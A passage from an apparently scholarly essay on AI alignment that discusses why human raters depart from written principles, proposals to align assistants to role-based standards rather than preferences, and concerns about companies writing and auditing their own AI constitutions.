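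Watching how raters work can help identify carelessness. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded what raters read before choosing. Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the text, which suggests care. Those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers, which suggests a hard decision more than a careless one. The raters also showed no tendency to pick whichever answer came first, which would be an easy shortcut for a careless rater.

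Self-interest is harder to detect, because raters can gain by agreeing with the company as well as by hurrying. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI chose raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Raters who want to keep such a job have a reason to predict what the company would say, much as Krupka and Weber's raters had a reason to predict one another's answers. Choices made this way may be better evidence of the company's standard than of the raters' own.

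To separate the explanations, a developer would need pairs of answers for which the explanations predict different choices. RM-Bench's hard pairs separate accuracy from length. Pairs in which the accurate answer takes longer to check would separate accuracy from convenience, especially if some raters were paid per answer and others per hour. Showing raters the same pair again weeks later would help identify slips, which should seldom recur. If a rater still departs from the written principles in these tests, and gives a reason that also predicts their choices on new pairs, an unstated norm becomes the most likely explanation.

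### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should not aim to satisfy raters' preferences. A rater who marks an answer as harmful is usually judging it by a standard rather than saying which answer they would like to receive, so the rating is useful only as evidence of what that standard requires. In their view, an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant should therefore follow the ideal of a good assistant rather than the preferences of a particular user or rater.

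On this view, a written norm is a target and need not describe anyone's motives. A shop can require clerks to return excess change without knowing whether any clerk, or the manager who wrote the rule, cares about honesty. Likewise, the developer does not need to know what raters privately value, so much of the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann identified no longer matters.

The developer still has to know why raters depart from the standard. The developer should correct the rating if the departure is a mistake, but correct the text if the departure shows that it leaves out something people agree on. The standard also needs a way to resolve conflicts between its parts. Yu and colleagues found that their reward model was generally more accurate when a principle set clear priorities and structured rules. But agreeing on priorities is much harder than agreeing that an assistant should be both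 helpful and harmless.

### Who writes the standard

One reply to this proposal is that the people who write standards also have interests. A bonus of only £0.50 slightly changed what people said about a pay rule, and a company that writes the standard for its own assistant has far more at stake. It could gain by ranking the user's satisfaction above accuracy, or by keeping a rule so vague that nobody could show the assistant had broken it. Buyl and colleagues warn of "alignment-washing", in which a list of principles gives a false impression of ethical conduct.

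A standard isn't wrong just because its author benefits from it, and a manager isn't wrong to return customers' change just because he wants to keep their business. Outsiders can read a published standard and object to it, which they cannot do with a standard hidden in millions of ratings. The objection that the author has an interest is stronger against the claim that people have agreed to the standard. People who had no part in writing it, or could not refuse it, have not agreed to it just because it is public.

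Clifford and colleagues' results imply that a company could also alter many decisions without changing its constitution, by changing the model that applies it. Training may also fail to pass on the raters' priorities. Buyl and colleagues trained two language models with reward models whose rankings of the principles were fairly similar to the HH raters' ranking. When the language models were asked to choose between answers, their rankings were no closer to the raters' than before training.

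Buyl and colleagues therefore want developers to publish how often choices go against the principles and which principles take priority when they conflict. Outsiders could then compare the written standard with the one that training rewards. Someone would still have to decide which option in each pair each principle favours, and a company that used its own model to decide this could make its record look almost as consistent as GPT-4o's.
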